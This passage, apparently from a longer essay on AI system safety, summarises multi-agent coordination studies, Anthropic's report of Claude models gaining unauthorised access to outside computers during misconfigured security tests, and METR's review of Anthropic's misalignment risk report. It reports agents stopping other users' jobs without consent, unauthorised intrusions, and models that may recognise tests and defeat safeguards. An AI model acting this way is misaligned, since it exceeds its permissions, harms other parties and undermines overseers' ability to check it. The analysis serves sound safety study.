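### An agent for each person

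The coders in those teams had a common task, but Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each worked for a different user and had to share a scarce resource. They compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served all the users, in 77 scenarios and with up to five models from several companies. The table gives their results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents in a team could communicate.

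| What the users shared | Measure of success | Coordinator | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for adding code before a release | Value of code added, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar, with facts spread over several calls | Urgent patients booked in time and displaced patients rebooked | 85% | 70% |

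In a fourth setting, users placed a group food order or made a joint booking, and one user had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. Coordinators honoured the request about twice as often as teams did.

Paliskara and colleagues found different problems in each setting. In the computing budget setting, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Adding a lead that ranked the jobs by value solved most of this problem, and teams of four and eight then did better than the coordinator.

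The clinic teams' failures did not come mainly from poor communication. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed an urgent patient whose details had come in over several calls, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end. With four of the five models, teams that could read shared notes but not send messages did as well as teams that could send them, or better. Instructions to book urgent patients that day, act on facts from other callers, and finish the booking before ending the call raised Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3% across all the clinic scenarios. The coordinator reached 84.3%, but it didn't have the same instructions, so this doesn't show that teams are better.

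The problem with the group orders was timing. Someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases the agent ordered before the message reached it. The researchers reran failed orders, blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% when nothing was changed. Letting only a lead check out made almost no difference (47%).

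That block is the kind of interlock the batch reactor lacked. It worked because the researchers had found out how this hazard arose. Appointing a lead had worked well for the computing budget but did not address this hazard. A company that only appointed a lead for every team of agents would fix just some of these problems.

The coordinator also had the advantage of receiving every user's request, while each agent in a team started with only one. Few real systems could copy this, because people who hire their own agents may not want to share one with strangers, and there may be no one with the authority to appoint a lead.

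### The model or the arrangement

In both experiments, changing the arrangement changed the outcome even though the model stayed the same. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an even better controlled test. Experimenters divided agents into 24 groups of nine, gave each group eight jobs to complete, and showed each agent a number. In one version, everyone in a group saw the same number, and in the other, they all saw different numbers. Both versions used the same 216 prompts, so only the grouping differed.

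Groups of agents running a model called Sol completed 5.12 jobs on average when the agents in a group shared a number and 7.25 when they didn't. Gemini's results were similar (5.50 and 7.25). Sol's agents chose the more popular of their options almost equally often in both versions, 160 and 158 times out of 216, but with mixed numbers those choices were better spread among the groups. Another model, Haiku, made the same choice whatever the number, so regrouping its agents had no effect.

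Haiku's result shows that the arrangement isn't the only cause. In Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis job, the same arrangement lowered one model's score by about 1 point and another's by 59. In Paliskara and colleagues' computing setting, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run and Opus 5 agents never did, a difference that comes from the models. Runs with interference also usually produced more total value, so someone who looked only at the group's score might have preferred the models that interfered.

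The results therefore support Kroll and colleagues' view that a good score for a model doesn't show that a system is safe, but they don't justify neglecting the model. Srinivasan and colleagues measured success by how close a team came to a well-behaved single agent, and their safety lead was another copy of the same model. If alignment training had given that model worse priorities, putting it in charge could have made the team behave worse.

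Some real incidents raise the same question. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. All four happened during security tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the internet.

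Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. It later found a fourth in transcripts it had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Since every case came from one partner's tests, the faulty set-up clearly mattered. According to a critic quoted by thezvi, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later retreated from this position, and Amodei has accepted that it could have handled the matter better.

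The first explanation is like blaming the false oil signal for the reactor accident. A correct configuration would have prevented all four incidents, but so would a model that checked whether its targets were real and stopped when it couldn't tell. The next configuration mistake of this kind would be just as dangerous if the model stayed the same, and fixing only the model would leave everyone relying on it to detect such mistakes.

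### METR's review

Anyone who wants to know whether a company's AI is safe enough has to consider the model and the company together. METR has begun to do this. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. In October 2026, METR also reviewed the part of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* on misalignment in high-stakes settings.

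Anthropic had argued that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment. It had also argued that if the models were misaligned, safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. It therefore concluded that the risk was low.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's best guess that the report's conclusion was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR gave less credit to alignment training and Anthropic's safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made METR think that the company's monitoring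 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

It matters a great deal which of the three reasons keeps the risk low. As a rough sketch:

Chance of catastrophe = chance that the models could cause one × chance that they would try × chance that the safeguards fail

Suppose the three chances are 2%, 10% and 50%. The result is 0.1%, or one in 1,000, almost entirely because the models probably couldn't do it. If a later model certainly could, and nothing else changed, the result would be 5%, which is fifty times higher. (These numbers are invented, and METR did not publish such a calculation.)

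The sketch is also too optimistic because, like the calculation for two identical pumps, it treats chances as independent when they aren't. A more capable model may be better at recognising tests, which makes it harder to find out whether it would try, and at defeating safeguards. Limited capability is a property of the model, but nobody designed it as a protection, and Anthropic is working quickly to remove it. If METR is right, the company needs better alignment training, better safeguards or both before that happens.

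The review was a fairly light check. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they had to judge the safeguards from the company's description. JPL's experts were in a similar position when they accepted Lockheed Martin's account of the lander's software. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it. It made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions were not changed. METR expects different terms for future reviews because Anthropic has announced that independent evaluators will get more access.
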